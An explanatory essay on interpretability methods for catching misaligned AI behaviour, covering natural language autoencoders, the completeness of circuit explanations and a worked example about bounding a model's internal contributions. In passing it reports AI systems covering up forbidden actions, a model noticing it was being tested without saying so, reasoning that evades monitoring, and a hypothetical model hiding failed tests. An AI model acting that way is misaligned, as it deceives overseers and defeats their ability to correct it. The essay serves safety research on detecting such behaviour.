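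Developers need to understand misaligned behaviour and catch it during training and use, but reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to do this. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. AI systems have also carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. The people investigating such incidents want to know which factors led to a particular action, and they can often make progress without explaining the whole network.

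*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool suited to this work. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model registered that it was being tested but did not say so.

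The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or understandable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods. A description covers what an activation contains, not how the model computed it or whether it affects the answer. Investigators can use descriptions to find things worth checking, but a description that doesn't mention deception is weak evidence that there is none. Lindsey says that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

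### Complete for which phenomenon?

In neuroscience, Haspel and colleagues (2023) ask for something close to the ambitious standard when they call for recording and perturbing the worm's whole nervous system. Interpretability researchers can already do both in any transformer whose weights they have, but they lack a way to tell when the results amount to an explanation.

Philosophers of science such as Carl Craver distinguish a sketch of a mechanism from a full account. A sketch has gaps, which words such as "process" or "encode" may hide. A full account describes all the parts, activities and connections relevant to the phenomenon, and nothing else. By this standard, the IOI explanation is partly a sketch, because it does not explain how the induction heads produce a position signal.

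Which details are relevant depends on the phenomenon being explained. An account of IOI can fully explain how the model picks the right name without fully explaining why it predicts a name at all. Adding details that affect neither would not improve the account.

Researchers can make any explanation complete by narrowing the question, but they must then narrow their conclusions as well. A circuit that is complete for choosing between two names in 15 templates doesn't support claims about other sentences. In safety work, the question is often fixed in advance, because developers want to know about deception wherever it occurs, not only on the prompts where researchers found a circuit.

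Hu and colleagues treat an explanation as a set of claims to revise as evidence comes in. They start from the premise that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, and add five principles:

1. Treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task information from a population of neurons after excluding those that individually responded to it.
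2. Distinguish information that a network contains from information it uses. Researchers can detect the category of a seen object in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of these signals predict how people categorise it.
3. Distinguish evidence that a component matters from evidence of what it does.
4. Work out how the components' roles depend on each other.
5. Find out what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider the original choice of unit.

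Researchers who apply the fifth principle have to return to the first. For example, in some language models the algorithm stays much the same during training while the attention heads that carry it out change. A description of the algorithm from one stage of training could then still hold at the next, even though a list of the heads would be out of date.

These principles help a researcher choose the next experiment. They also fit the evidence on rival explanations of small networks, where later teams revised accounts that had passed many tests. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs a rule for when to stop testing and a limit on how much may remain unexplained, and the principles include neither.

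### Fixing a behaviour or ruling out a cause

Suppose a model covers up a failed test whenever an internal score exceeds 1. Researchers have found a component that adds *a* to this score, and everything else in the model adds *r*:

score = *a* + *r*.

On the prompts where the cover-ups occurred, *a* is 3 and *r* lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Ablating the component lowers the score to 0.5 or less, so the cover-ups stop on those prompts. A developer who only wants fewer cover-ups could use this fix without knowing what makes up *r*, after checking for side effects and testing it on new prompts.

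To claim that nothing else in the model can cause a cover-up, the developer would have to show that *r* never exceeds 1 on any input the claim covers. A proven upper limit of 0.8 would show this, but an average of 0.2 over a large sample would not, because *r* could still be 4 on a rare input. A proven upper limit of 2.5 would leave the question open even if the highest value anyone had found was 0.5, since the true maximum could lie anywhere between the two.

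The developer could make the claim without understanding every part of *r*, as long as the limit was low enough, but they could not leave *r* out of the analysis. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he hopes that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Finding one effective component may be enough to block a known jailbreak, but blocking all of them requires a limit on what the rest of the model can do, including on prompts that nobody has tried.
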